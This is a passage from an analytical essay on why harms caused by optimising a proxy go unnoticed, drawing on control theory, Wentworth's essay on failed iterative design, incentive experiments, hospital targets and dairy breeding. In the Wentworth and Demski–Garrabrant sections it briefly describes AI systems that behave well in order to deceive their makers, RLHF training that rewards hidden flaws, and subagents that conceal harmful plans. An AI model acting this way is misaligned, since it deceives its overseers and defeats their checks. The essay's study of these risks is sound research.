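Repaying the debt also gets more expensive over time, and repayment lowers the number that people watch. At the beginning, the borrower could have cleared the debt by letting the account go about £10,000 into the red. After 69 years, paying it off at £1 million a year takes a decade and adds £5 million in interest, so the account has to go £15 million into the red. A manager whose bonus depends on the account has a reason to delay repayment even after discovering the debt.

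If the lenders were more generous and would advance £10 million a year, the account would look normal for 92 years, and by then the debt would be £100 million. In the water example heavier use brought the warning forward, but here a stronger controller delays it and allows more damage to build up first. Harder optimisation can therefore lead to earlier or later discovery, depending on whether the extra effort goes into using up the hidden stock or into keeping the visible number steady.

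The borrower's situation is an example of *unstable zero dynamics*. Isidori (2013), in *The zero dynamics of a nonlinear system*, defines zero dynamics as the internal behaviour of a system when its starting point and inputs keep its output at exactly zero. In the example this behaviour is dx₂/dt = x₂, which is unstable because any debt, however small, grows without limit. Sanjeevini, Islam and Bernstein (2022), in *On the zero dynamics of linear input–output models*, call the underlying property of linear systems "output zeroing", meaning that a control can be active the whole time without showing in the output.

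Isidori also points out that the feedback that holds the output constant causes a loss of observability, meaning that different internal states produce identical outputs. A borrower who owes £20,000 and covers the interest with new loans has the same bank balance as one who owes £10,000. Without the new loans, a bank clerk could work out each debt from how fast the balance fell. The new loans remove that information from the account, but it remains in the loan record, since the borrower has to borrow exactly as much as the interest requires. Someone who tracked the effort needed to keep the number steady would therefore find the problem early. In a school, the equivalent might be a rising bill for supply teachers while scores stay the same.

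Engineers treat this as a hazard to rule out before they build a controller. According to *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (2026), many control methods require stable zero dynamics, because stability keeps the internal states within bounds while the output follows its target. *Tracking Through Decoupling Singularities* (2026) describes a controller for systems with more states than regulated outputs. The method has to assume that the remaining states are stable, because a bounded control signal does not guarantee that they stay within bounds. Many systems meet this condition. If teachers recover from a hard term over the holidays, for example, the strain fades and steady scores don't hide serious damage.

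The hazard can arise even when the measured number is a safety limit. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) study safety filters, which are programs that check every command to a machine and override any that might break such a limit. In one simulation, the filter kept a quantity x₁ from falling below zero, as required, but another quantity, x₃, grew without bound. Without the filter, the same machine was stable and x₁ still stayed above zero. The filter had intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the filter's rule allowed. When Choi and colleagues changed one parameter so that x₃ tended to die away by itself, the filter no longer made x₃ grow without bound.

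They also simulated a cart with a pole balanced on it. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. They stopped the drift by adding a rule about the cart's movement, and the pole still stayed within its limit. This worked because the machine had two controls, a force on the cart and a torque on the pole, and because the designers knew where the cart was. The borrower in the earlier example has only one control, so no rule could both keep the account at zero and reduce the debt.

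### Wentworth on why trial and error fails

These examples explain how a harm can leave the proxy unchanged, but not why nobody measures the water or reads the loan agreements. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, takes up that question for artificial intelligence. In most technical fields, he writes, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and this works well. He argues that if AI destroys humanity, it will probably be because this process failed somewhere. His readers were already familiar with two possible reasons, a very sudden jump in AI capability and an AI system behaving well to deceive its makers, but he concentrates on more ordinary ones.

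One reason is that incentives hide problems. An executive offers developers a bonus for every change that reduces the error messages on her dashboard, and they respond by writing software that fails without producing a message. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and over time probably more. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same defect, because it rewards behaviour whose problems the raters overlook. This can happen without anyone intending it. Managers who promote people whose projects appear to have no problems will promote some who are good at avoiding problems and some whose problems are hard to see.

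Another reason is that people may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works and the plans spread, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not lead anyone to ask, because it works perfectly. Even a correct warning can be useless to someone who cannot judge it. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not tell whether a heap of dung, charcoal and sulphur was dangerous, or which of two advisers was right if they disagreed about it. Consulting experts does not solve the problem, because a person who cannot judge the work usually cannot judge the experts either.

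The feedback may also take decades to arrive. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol. He thinks only a large-scale test lasting decades could have revealed its harm.

For the essay's last reason, Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily and soon. A campaigner can learn this way how to win someone's vote, but not whether that vote would help create the society the voter wants. For goals that are harder to measure, people use proxies, such as reported crimes in place of actual crime, and Christiano expects these to diverge from what people care about. He thinks people will correct the proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to continue, and that there may be no single moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong.

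Wentworth's essay gives good reasons to expect some harms to escape notice, but some of those reasons would apply equally in a world without targets. Incentives and measurement both involve a proxy, while ignorance and slow feedback can hide harm without one. The fusion generator would be just as dangerous if its inventor had no target, and a slow poison would take just as long to act if nobody were maximising sales.

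### Replies, and Wentworth's answers

One reader replied in the comments that the success of iterative design is a matter of degree, and that the same technique can solve some problems while hiding others. Suppose the executive's software has 100 faults, and her bonus scheme leads the developers to repair 60 and silence the other 40. The dashboard shows no errors even though 40 faults remain, but customers do have 60 fewer faults to deal with. Whether the scheme was worthwhile depends on how serious the 40 are and whether anybody can still find them.

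Wentworth answered that companies already repair the faults that customers and engineers can see, without help from safety researchers. More research on such faults would matter only if the difficulty of the problem fell within a narrow range, which he thought small enough to ignore. He also put the probability that trial and error will fail to align very capable AI close to 1. That judgement is specific to AI, and for other technologies he concedes a good deal by accepting that businesses routinely find and repair visible problems.

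Another reader argued that societies already have a remedy. A company that hides its problems loses customers, and a government that does so loses elections or is overthrown. On this view, the organisation collapses before its problems can threaten outsiders, and its members join healthier ones. Where this is not enough, the law can intervene. Wentworth's essay partly answers this argument, since he writes that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems at every level and that the public usually finds out after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived this only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

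He gave a more useful answer three years later, in the comments on Max Harms's post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He wrote that market feedback can work as long as a reasonable share of customers can recognise a problem. For example, if users are annoyed by misleading headlines in a social media feed, they complain or leave, and the company changes what it optimises. If the feed shows people only opinions they already hold, each user may be happy with it but can still notice the effect on other people. If nobody connects an effect with the feed, neither complaints nor competition will remove it.

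Competition is also limited when the harm is an externality. If a factory's waste poisons people downstream who do not buy its products, its customers have no reason to leave even if they know. A rival that pays to treat its waste has higher costs and may be the one to go out of business. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for harms that customers both suffer and recognise, and weakest for the scattered harms to third parties that the lateness claim is mostly about.

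Harms was defending the value of imperfect tests. A teacher who wants pupils to understand algebra can see only their answers, which might come from cheating or a few memorised tricks. But the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room or ask for an essay on the principles, and each result is some evidence about what the pupil understands. Wentworth objected that people who use an easy measurement as evidence about something hard to observe are often so wrong about how the two are connected that they may revise their opinion in the wrong direction. He thought they would usually do better to ignore the measurement. That seems too strong for algebra, where teachers know a great deal about how pupils cheat. It is more persuasive for a measure like M3, where the officials' understanding of the connection was out of date.

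### Three routes by which harm comes to light

The visibility claim covers only one way people discover a harm, through a fall in the optimiser's own proxy. They can also discover it when it lowers another party's proxy or shows up on an independent measure. To include these in the water example, suppose a nearby town draws on the same underground store through shallower wells, which begin to fail when the store falls to 70 units. Suppose also that a geologist checks the water level once a year.

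| How the harm comes to light | What happens | Farmers use 5 a year | Farmers use 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measure | The geologist records a fall in the water level | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Another party's proxy | The town's water supply drops | Year 10 | Year 5 |
| The optimiser's own proxy | The farmers' harvest drops | Year 20 | Year 10 |

The farmers' own harvest is the last of these to change because of the depths chosen for the wells. If the town had the deeper wells, the farmers would suffer first.

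When damage eventually affects the optimiser's own proxy, the people who discover it are the ones who can stop causing it, and they now have a reason to. That is a great advantage, but damage that never affects the proxy, such as the loss of music, can't be discovered this way.

Another party's proxy can reveal harm only if that party loses something it tracks. Britain's 1980 recession came to light this way, through ICI's losses. The affected party must also be able to trace its loss to the cause. The town might blame a dry summer, or drill deeper wells and restore its supply, which would hide the decline for a few more years. Finally, the affected party needs enough influence to be heard. ICI had that influence with ministers, but a few households with a dry well might not have it with the farmers or anyone else.

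An independent measure can work from the first year, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't require somebody's proxy to worsen. But someone must have thought to measure the right thing, and in Wentworth's fusion example nobody has. Someone must also pay for the measurement and keep taking it. Even then, a geologist's records may sit in a filing cabinet for 19 years while the farmers go on pumping. In that case, one person has noticed the harm but nobody responsible has acknowledged it.

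The visibility claim is therefore true only where the other two ways of discovering the harm are missing or fail. To test the claim in a real case, an investigator has to ask when the proxy fell, who else was losing something, and who else was measuring.

### What optimisation adds

A natural drought could also lower the underground store by 3 units a year. If nobody measured the water, the farmers would take just as long to discover the loss as if they had caused it themselves. Pumping causes the damage in the original example, but the farmers discover it late because nobody measures the water. Anyone who attributes late discovery to a proxy has to show that people would have noticed the harm sooner without it.

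Damage can leave the measured number unchanged in several ways. In the debt example, the effort to hold the bank account at zero removed a signal that would otherwise have been there from the first year. The executive's dashboard is an example of another way. When people fix or silence whatever shows up on a measure, the remaining problems are disproportionately those it does not catch. The remaining harm may be smaller in total, as it was with the 100 faults, but it is harder to find.

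The people or systems that do the work may also have their own goals. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that needs money to save the world and creates a second agent whose only goal is to make money. The second agent may propose plans that seem only to earn money but would destroy the world to earn more. Demski and Garrabrant add that a broad enough search for good solutions can turn up such agents by accident, and that these agents would have a reason to appear to share the searcher's goal. They present this as an unsolved problem in the theory of agents, so it shows how concealment could arise without anyone planning it, but not how often it does.

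Finally, optimisation may remove the gauge itself. A yearly survey of the water costs money and does not improve this year's harvest, just as a survey of teachers' morale takes time that could go to arithmetic. By the reasoning behind Theorem 1, an optimiser that pursues only the proxy will cut the survey along with everything else the proxy leaves out. The same pressure then causes the damage and removes the means of detecting it. This is the strongest theoretical support for the visibility claim, but it applies only to gauges that the optimiser pays for, and not, for example, to a geologist whom the state employs to monitor the farmers' water.

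Optimisation can also make harm easier to discover. People who are trying to raise a number watch it closely, so they may spot a fall that others would miss. Heavier pumping makes the harvest fail sooner, but it also makes the water level drop faster, and a rapid drop is harder to mistake for the effect of the weather. We cannot tell from theory whether the concealment or the extra attention matters more. To find out, a researcher would have to compare people who work to a target with similar people who do not, and separately record what the target leaves out in both groups.

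## Experiments on people who work to a target

Economists have made comparisons of this kind in schools and factories. They have looked for substitutes in hospitals, where a target usually applies to everyone at once. Much of this work tests a theory about pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for measured output. They argued that most jobs have several parts, and that a bonus for one part changes how workers divide their attention among all of them.

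### When a flat wage is best

One of their examples is a teacher whose school can measure basic skills through tests but cannot measure curiosity or clear thinking. The teacher is happy to work up to a certain number of hours, needs a reason to work more, and finds teaching either kind of skill equally tiring. On a flat wage, the teacher has no reason to prefer one kind of teaching and will divide the time as the school asks. Once the school pays a bonus for test scores, only time spent on tested skills earns the teacher more, so all the time goes to those skills.

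Suppose each kind of teaching benefits pupils by ten points times the square root of the weekly hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. A conscientious teacher willingly works 32 hours a week, while one who is often absent works 8. With a bonus, each works 17 hours more.

| Teacher and pay | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Benefit in tested skills | Benefit in untested skills | Total |
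|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, flat wage | 16 | 16 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Conscientious, bonus | 49 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Often absent, flat wage | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Often absent, bonus | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The conscientious teacher works 50% longer, but the pupils end up worse off. The other teacher's pupils gain ten points, though the bonus is worthwhile only if that gain is worth more than 17 extra hours of work. The benefit in tested skills rises by exactly 30 points in both cases, so a school that looked only at test results could not tell which bonus had done harm.

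Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without its unmeasured part. Among contracts that combine a fixed sum with a rate per unit of measured performance, the best one for such work sets the rate at zero. They think this is why homeowners rarely put a lateness penalty in a builder's contract, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder facing a penalty could finish on time by taking less care over details that the owner cannot specify. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality, often include such penalties.

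Tasks usually compete less completely than this. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

*b* = *V*₁ − *d* × *V*₂

where *V*₁ is the value of another hour on tested skills, *V*₂ is the value of another hour on untested skills, and *d* is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. If the two values are £10 and £12 and each tested hour displaces half an untested one, the best bonus is £4 an hour. If it displaces a whole hour, the answer is −£2, and the school would do better to discourage extra test practice. But if practice in basic skills makes the other teaching easier, so that each extra hour brings half an hour more of it, the best bonus is £16. When test scores depend partly on luck and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

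A worker paid for each item produced may neglect a machine if nobody records its gradual decline, much as the farmers ran down their water. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that don't require better measurement. The employer can give maintenance to someone else, or the worker can own the machine and bear the loss. Their example of the second is fast food, where the owner of a franchised restaurant kept at least 90 per cent of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay.

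### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested teacher incentives in 100 poorly performing primary schools in western Kenya. In 50 of them, chosen at random, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the school's average marks in the government's district exams over two years. A missed exam counted as a very low mark, so schools could not raise their average by keeping weak pupils away.

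By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. A gain of that size would lift a pupil from the middle of the class past about 9 in every 100 pupils. About two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. Marks in the exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but marks in a separate exam, which the charity set without prizes, hardly changed. Teachers were still absent about one day in five and did not set more homework, but the number of test preparation sessions increased. The year after the prizes stopped, the schools' advantage on the formula had disappeared.

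Here the proxy rose with little sign that pupils had learned more in general. The prizes failed in that respect, but Glewwe and colleagues found no harm when they checked the separate exam, homework, attendance and the number of pupils leaving school. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and even the difference between the results of the two exams could be due to chance.

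A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 100 schools that paid bonuses for the whole school's improvement, 100 that paid each teacher for their own pupils' improvement, and 100 that paid no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point rise in average mathematics and language marks, above a minimum gain in the first year. The typical bonus was expected to be about 3 per cent of annual salary. Outside examiners ran the tests, which included unfamiliar questions designed to detect rote learning.

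After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which nobody received a bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the improvement in mathematics and language could account for nearly all of the gains in science and social studies. A child who reads better can learn more from a social studies book. This is good evidence that rewarded and unrewarded subjects can support each other, but it is weaker evidence about subjects like music, which gain little from better reading.

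The gains also persisted while the bonuses continued. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus scheme were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that a bonus is more likely to help where teachers do little without one, as with the often absent teacher in the table. An earlier survey found that on any given day a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Absence cannot be the whole explanation, because it was nearly as common in the Kenyan schools. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that prizes for a whole school may encourage only low-effort ways of raising marks, while individual bonuses may lead teachers to change how they teach. The Indian results partly fit this.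 After two years, individual bonuses had raised marks by 0.28 standard deviations and whole-school bonuses by 0.15, so the whole-school bonuses helped less but still helped.

### Hidden defects in Chinese factories

The clearest evidence of damage comes from five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian that made clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers there doing simple jobs such as packaging. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of it, and they didn't record who had made the items they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors to check every worker's output in secret, away from the workplace or after the workers had gone home.

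Each session lasted about three days. After a period of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped conditions. In one session the bonus averaged about 40 per cent of the basic wage.

Workers produced 9 per cent more than normal with only the encouraging letter and about 26 per cent more with the bonus. Faults, which the inspectors counted as a share of all the faults a worker could have made, averaged 0.9 per cent during normal work, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus.

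Almost all the effect came from workers normally on a flat hourly wage. Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised their output by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. Workers already on piece rates increased their output by less than 4 per cent, with no clear change in defects. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

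Piece rates may still harm quality. In the researchers' model, workers on piece rates have already shifted some effort from quality to quantity before the experiment begins, so a further bonus has less effect. The jobs also differed between the two groups of factories, so their normal levels of quality are hard to compare.

The bonus may still have been worthwhile even though the defect rate doubled, because defects were rare to begin with and output rose even after subtracting them. Whether a factory gained depends on how much a faulty alarm costs and who pays for it. If the buyer bears the loss, it is an externality, and the factory's accounts could show a profit from a change that did more harm than good.

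An earlier experiment by Hossain and List took place in one of the same factories, but on jobs where managers could see the quality of the work. A bonus for quantity did not reduce quality there. The comparison is informal because the jobs differed, but it suggests that an independent measure can prevent damage as well as reveal it. Workers who know that someone can trace their mistakes have a reason to avoid them, even if nobody pays for accuracy.

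### The four-hour target in English hospitals

From December 2004, England's public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 per cent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient kept longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Many doctors feared that the time limit would override their judgement.

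Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The target applied everywhere, so they had no hospitals without it for comparison and used the pattern of waiting times instead. An unusually large number of patients left the emergency department just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from that mark to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target, and therefore how many the target had moved from after four hours to before. They then calculated the death rate they would expect among everyone who left shortly before the mark, given that the group now included these patients, and compared it with the actual rate.

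The target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those whose stay it brought under four hours. It also distorted treatment as critics had predicted, with doctors ordering more tests and admitting more patients to wards. Many of these admissions seem to have done little except end the recorded wait, and government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent as a result. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. The published version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), gives the same figures for the average stay and for deaths. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that mortality within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

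The estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. Gruber and colleagues compared recorded characteristics such as age and found little difference, but doctors may have chosen patients by unrecorded signs. If they tended to hurry the less seriously ill, the target would look more beneficial than it was.

To find out why fewer people died, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The fall in deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the reduction in waiting. The fall in deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding strongly affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. This suggests that shorter waits were the cause, but the researchers acknowledge in a VoxEU summary that these comparisons do not prove it. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher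 mortality* (Black, 2022) cites two other studies that linked longer waits to more deaths, one from Canada and a later one covering two years of English records.

Survival improved even though the target did not measure it. At least for waits of around four hours, time in the emergency department turned out to be a reasonable proxy for survival, which mattered much more. This might not be true of a one-hour target, which could leave doctors too little time to diagnose patients.

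### Penalties for readmission in the United States

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, has reduced its payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of discharge. This policy, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can lower its readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, or by turning away people who need to come back, some of whom may die.

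Readmissions fell, but researchers disagree about whether the programme increased deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018), in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared death rates before and after the government announced the programme and then began to impose penalties. They found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster than earlier trends would predict for patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not for those with heart attacks. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Network Open*, also used Medicare records but found no increase they could link to the programme. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme began. In the same year, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare concluded that the programme had reduced readmissions without increasing deaths.

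Part of the disagreement is about whether to count deaths from admission or from discharge. Suppose that 100 patients enter hospital and 10 die within 45 days, 4 of them on the ward and 6 at home. If doctors begin to discharge dying patients sooner, 2 might die on the ward and 8 at home. Deaths after discharge would then rise by a third, although the total would still be 10. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant association between the programme and deaths within 45 days of admission, and partly for this reason they called for more research before anyone blamed the policy.

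Both studies also have to estimate what would have happened without the programme. If hospitals treat milder cases elsewhere, the patients they still admit will be sicker on average, and a larger share of them will die even if care stays the same. Adjusting for this requires good records of how ill each patient was. The evidence therefore does not establish that the penalties caused deaths, but it does not rule this out for particular groups of patients.

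### Treating the measure as the goal

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows that curiosity matters but neglects it because it doesn't raise the teacher's pay. People may also forget the difference between the measure and the goal. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*. A manager whose company wants satisfied customers, and who sees a survey score every week, may come to think that a higher score is the same thing as greater satisfaction.

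In *Lost in Translation*, Jongwoon Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler (2012) had participants act as managers in a company with a stated strategy, and paid them on either one measure of a strategic aim or several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to act as though it were the aim itself, presumably because several different measures are harder to mistake for a single aim.

Surrogation could delay the discovery of harm because it affects the people best placed to notice it. A teacher who drops a discussion to make room for test practice can still tell the head teacher what the pupils are losing, unless the teacher believes that the scores are the education. But the experiment concerned managers' judgements in an artificial task, so it cannot show how often surrogation happens at work or how long it lasts.

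Surrogation does not always lead to bad results. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who complained that staff in an English emergency department no longer referred to patients by name or condition, but by how long they had been there. That sounds like surrogation, and it may have been unpleasant for patients, but the waiting-time target appears to have reduced deaths.

### What decides whether unmeasured work suffers

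A target's effect on the unmeasured parts of a job seems to depend most on whether they compete with the measured parts. Speed competed with care in the Chinese factories, while better reading helped Indian pupils in other subjects and shorter waits probably helped English patients survive. This is hard to know beforehand. Many hospital staff expected the four-hour target to worsen care, and they were right about unnecessary admissions but apparently wrong about deaths. An employer who assumed that everything unmeasured would get worse would have rejected the target.

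The effect of a target also depends on how much unused effort people have. Where people could easily do more, a target can raise the measured part of their work without taking much from the rest. The claim that targets harm unmeasured work is therefore most plausible for people who already work hard and conscientiously, since they have to take the extra effort from their other work. The Chinese results are a partial exception, because workers on a flat wage had plenty of room to speed up but still became less careful when nobody could trace a defect to the person who made it.

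A longer experiment might give a different result, because a worker can keep up an unusual pace for a three-day factory session without wearing out a machine or leaving the job.

The studies test the damage claim much better than the visibility claim. Researchers found the defects in Fujian because they had hired inspectors to look for them, and the experiments ended long before any loss of quality could have reduced the factories' output or sales, so the studies can't show how long the managers would have taken to notice. The Kenyan study shows that asking people may not be enough. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports showed no increase.

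People can be slow to discover how a target affects things it does not measure, even when the effect is a benefit, as it was in the English case. Deaths were in national records throughout, yet the target had been in force for more than 13 years when Gruber and colleagues first circulated their estimate in 2018. To find the effect, someone had to connect those records with waiting times and work out what would have happened without the target.

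## Long records from breeding, forestry and fishing

The experiments on teachers and factory workers ended too soon to show what happens when people neglect something for decades. Dairy breeders, foresters and fishing fleets have each pursued a single yield figure for that long and kept records. In all three industries, something the figure did not measure got worse, and the records show at least roughly when people noticed.

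### A small loss beside a large gain

A breeder who wants more milk chooses parents with good milk records, and this changes every other trait that shares genes with milk yield. Geneticists call the change in a trait Y that follows from selecting on a trait X the *correlated response*, and they predict it for each generation with the formula

CR = *i* × *h*X × *h*Y × *r* × σY

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, which is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, in standard deviations. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences, and *h*X and *h*Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same genes affect both traits. The last term, σY, is the standard deviation of trait Y.

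Suppose a breeder keeps the top fifth of animals for milk, which makes *i* about 1.4. Let *h*X be 0.6 for milk, *h*Y be 0.2 for fertility, and *r* be −0.4. Milk then rises by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.50 standard deviations per generation, and fertility falls by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.07. These values are fairly close to real ones. In *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) estimated heritabilities of 0.26 for milk and 0.037 for *days open*, the number of days between a cow's calving and her next pregnancy. The genetic correlation between the two was 0.38, so genes for more milk tend to delay pregnancy.

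A loss of 0.07 standard deviations is hard to see on a farm. Days open have a standard deviation of about 75 days between cows, so the loss comes to 5 days per generation, or roughly one day a year if a generation takes five years. In a herd of 100 cows, chance alone moves the yearly average by about 7.5 days. The farmer would need about 14 years of records to be reasonably sure of the trend, even if the weather, the feed and the staff never changed. In a national database of a million cows, chance moves the average by less than a tenth of a day, so a statistician could detect the same trend almost at once.

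Comparing cows with one another does not help the farmer much either. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, explain that the observed correlation between two traits has a genetic part and an environmental part. With the values above, the genetic part is *h*X × *h*Y × *r*, or only −0.05. If cows that get better care give more milk and also conceive a little sooner, an environmental correlation of 0.06 is enough to cancel the genetic part. The cows would then show no link between milk and fertility, even though breeding for milk kept reducing fertility. In the American data, the observed correlation between milk and days open was 0.11, less than a third of the genetic one.

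### Side effects in farm animals

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. They found the most striking damage in meat chickens, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age. In one comparison, 9.7 per cent of commercial chickens from 1991 died within 42 days, compared with 2.2 per cent of chickens from a line that researchers had bred at random since 1957. A disorder of bone growth in the leg affected 47.5 per cent of the commercial birds and 1.2 per cent of the others. The lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

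Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when they mated. A flock that cannot reproduce produces no meat, so this could have forced breeders to stop selecting for weight. Instead they adopted artificial insemination and continued. Even damage that threatens the proxy may therefore not lead anyone to change course if a technical remedy is available.

The evidence for dairy cattle is more mixed. Several research stations bred one group of cows for high yield and kept another for comparison, which separates the effect of breeding from that of management. In an experiment on Jerseys, the high-yielding cows took 110 days to become pregnant after calving and the others took 99. In a small experiment on Holsteins, the figures were 217 and 74 days. In a larger Holstein experiment, the change in this interval over the years did not differ between the groups, and in another experiment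 high-yielding cows needed no more inseminations than the others. One group of cows with high genetic potential for milk had more digestive disorders and foot rot than a low-potential group, but no more respiratory disease. Genetic studies tended to link high yield to more udder infections and leg problems, but also to fewer ovarian cysts. Rauw and colleagues were looking for undesirable effects, so their review cannot show what share of unmeasured traits got worse.

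They explain the damage with a theory about limited resources. An animal has only so much feed and body fat to divide among making milk, fighting infection, reproducing and its other needs. If breeders select for more milk, the traits outside the breeding goal are likely to lose resources first. This is close to the reasoning behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, with feed in place of a budget. The theory may also explain why data from before 1970 showed little or no link between high yield and poor fertility, while researchers reported one more often after 1975. Cows giving modest amounts of milk may have had reserves to spare, like the farmers whose underground store was still nearly full.

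### Forty years of falling fertility in American cows

Norman, Guinan and colleagues report in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* that days open among American Holsteins rose by 37 days from 1960 to 2000. The illustrative values above would give about 40 days, but the match is partly luck, because breeding did not cause the whole rise. Norman, Guinan and colleagues attribute about 75 per cent of it to selection for yield, but VanRaden and colleagues, who built the first national evaluation of cow fertility, put the genetic share of the decline in fertility at about 40 per cent.

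A recent revision shows how hard it is to separate the effects of breeding from those of management. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which publishes the American evaluations, used to assume that every farmer waited the same number of days after a calving before trying to breed the cow again, but farmers' practice had changed over the past 20 to 25 years. CDCB's fact sheet *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) describes a new model that allows for this change. The new model shows a rising genetic trend in fertility, where the old one showed it flat or falling. The average young Holstein bull's rating moved from 0.6 points below the breed's base to 0.67 above it, although the bulls themselves had not changed. The rise in days open before 2000 still stands, because farmers recorded it directly, but the revision is a reason to treat both estimates of the genetic share with caution.

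People noticed the decline in cows' fertility long before anyone bred cows to counter it. Norman, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *Reproductive status of Holstein and Jersey cows in the United States*, trace the concern back several decades. Infertility was already one of the most common reasons for culling cows in the 1960s. In 1981 Berger and colleagues wrote that most centres processing farm records routinely monitored the interval between calvings. They cited studies in which this interval was growing by about a day a year in the Midwest, but they did not know the national trend. In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman warned that continued success in breeding for production might reduce fertility so much that breeders would have to select for fertility too. He also asked whether physiologists might find techniques that would make this unnecessary.

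The national records contained the data to answer Berger's question. VanRaden and colleagues write that nobody evaluated these data routinely because the heritability of fertility was only about 4 per cent. That was a poor reason to leave fertility out. When heritability is low, one cow's record is weak evidence about her genes, but a bull may have hundreds of daughters, and their average is good evidence about his. Fertility also varies so widely between cows that even a small inherited share of the variation is worth selecting for.

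People saw this harm and discounted it. No fall in yield revealed it, because milk per cow kept rising throughout, and the genetic merit of cows for milk was still increasing by about 120 kilograms a year when Norman, Wright and colleagues wrote. The decline did reduce profit, because farmers paid for more inseminations and replaced more cows.

### Adding other traits to the index

American breeders choose bulls partly by an economic index, which the Department of Agriculture first published in 1971. It combined milk and fat into a single dollar figure. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, describes how the weights changed. The department added protein in the 1970s, but for over 20 years the index included only yield. In 1994 it became Net Merit and began to include longevity and a measure of udder infection. The department added body shape in 2000, and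 fertility and ease of calving in 2003.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Longevity and udder health | Body shape and size | Fertility and calving |
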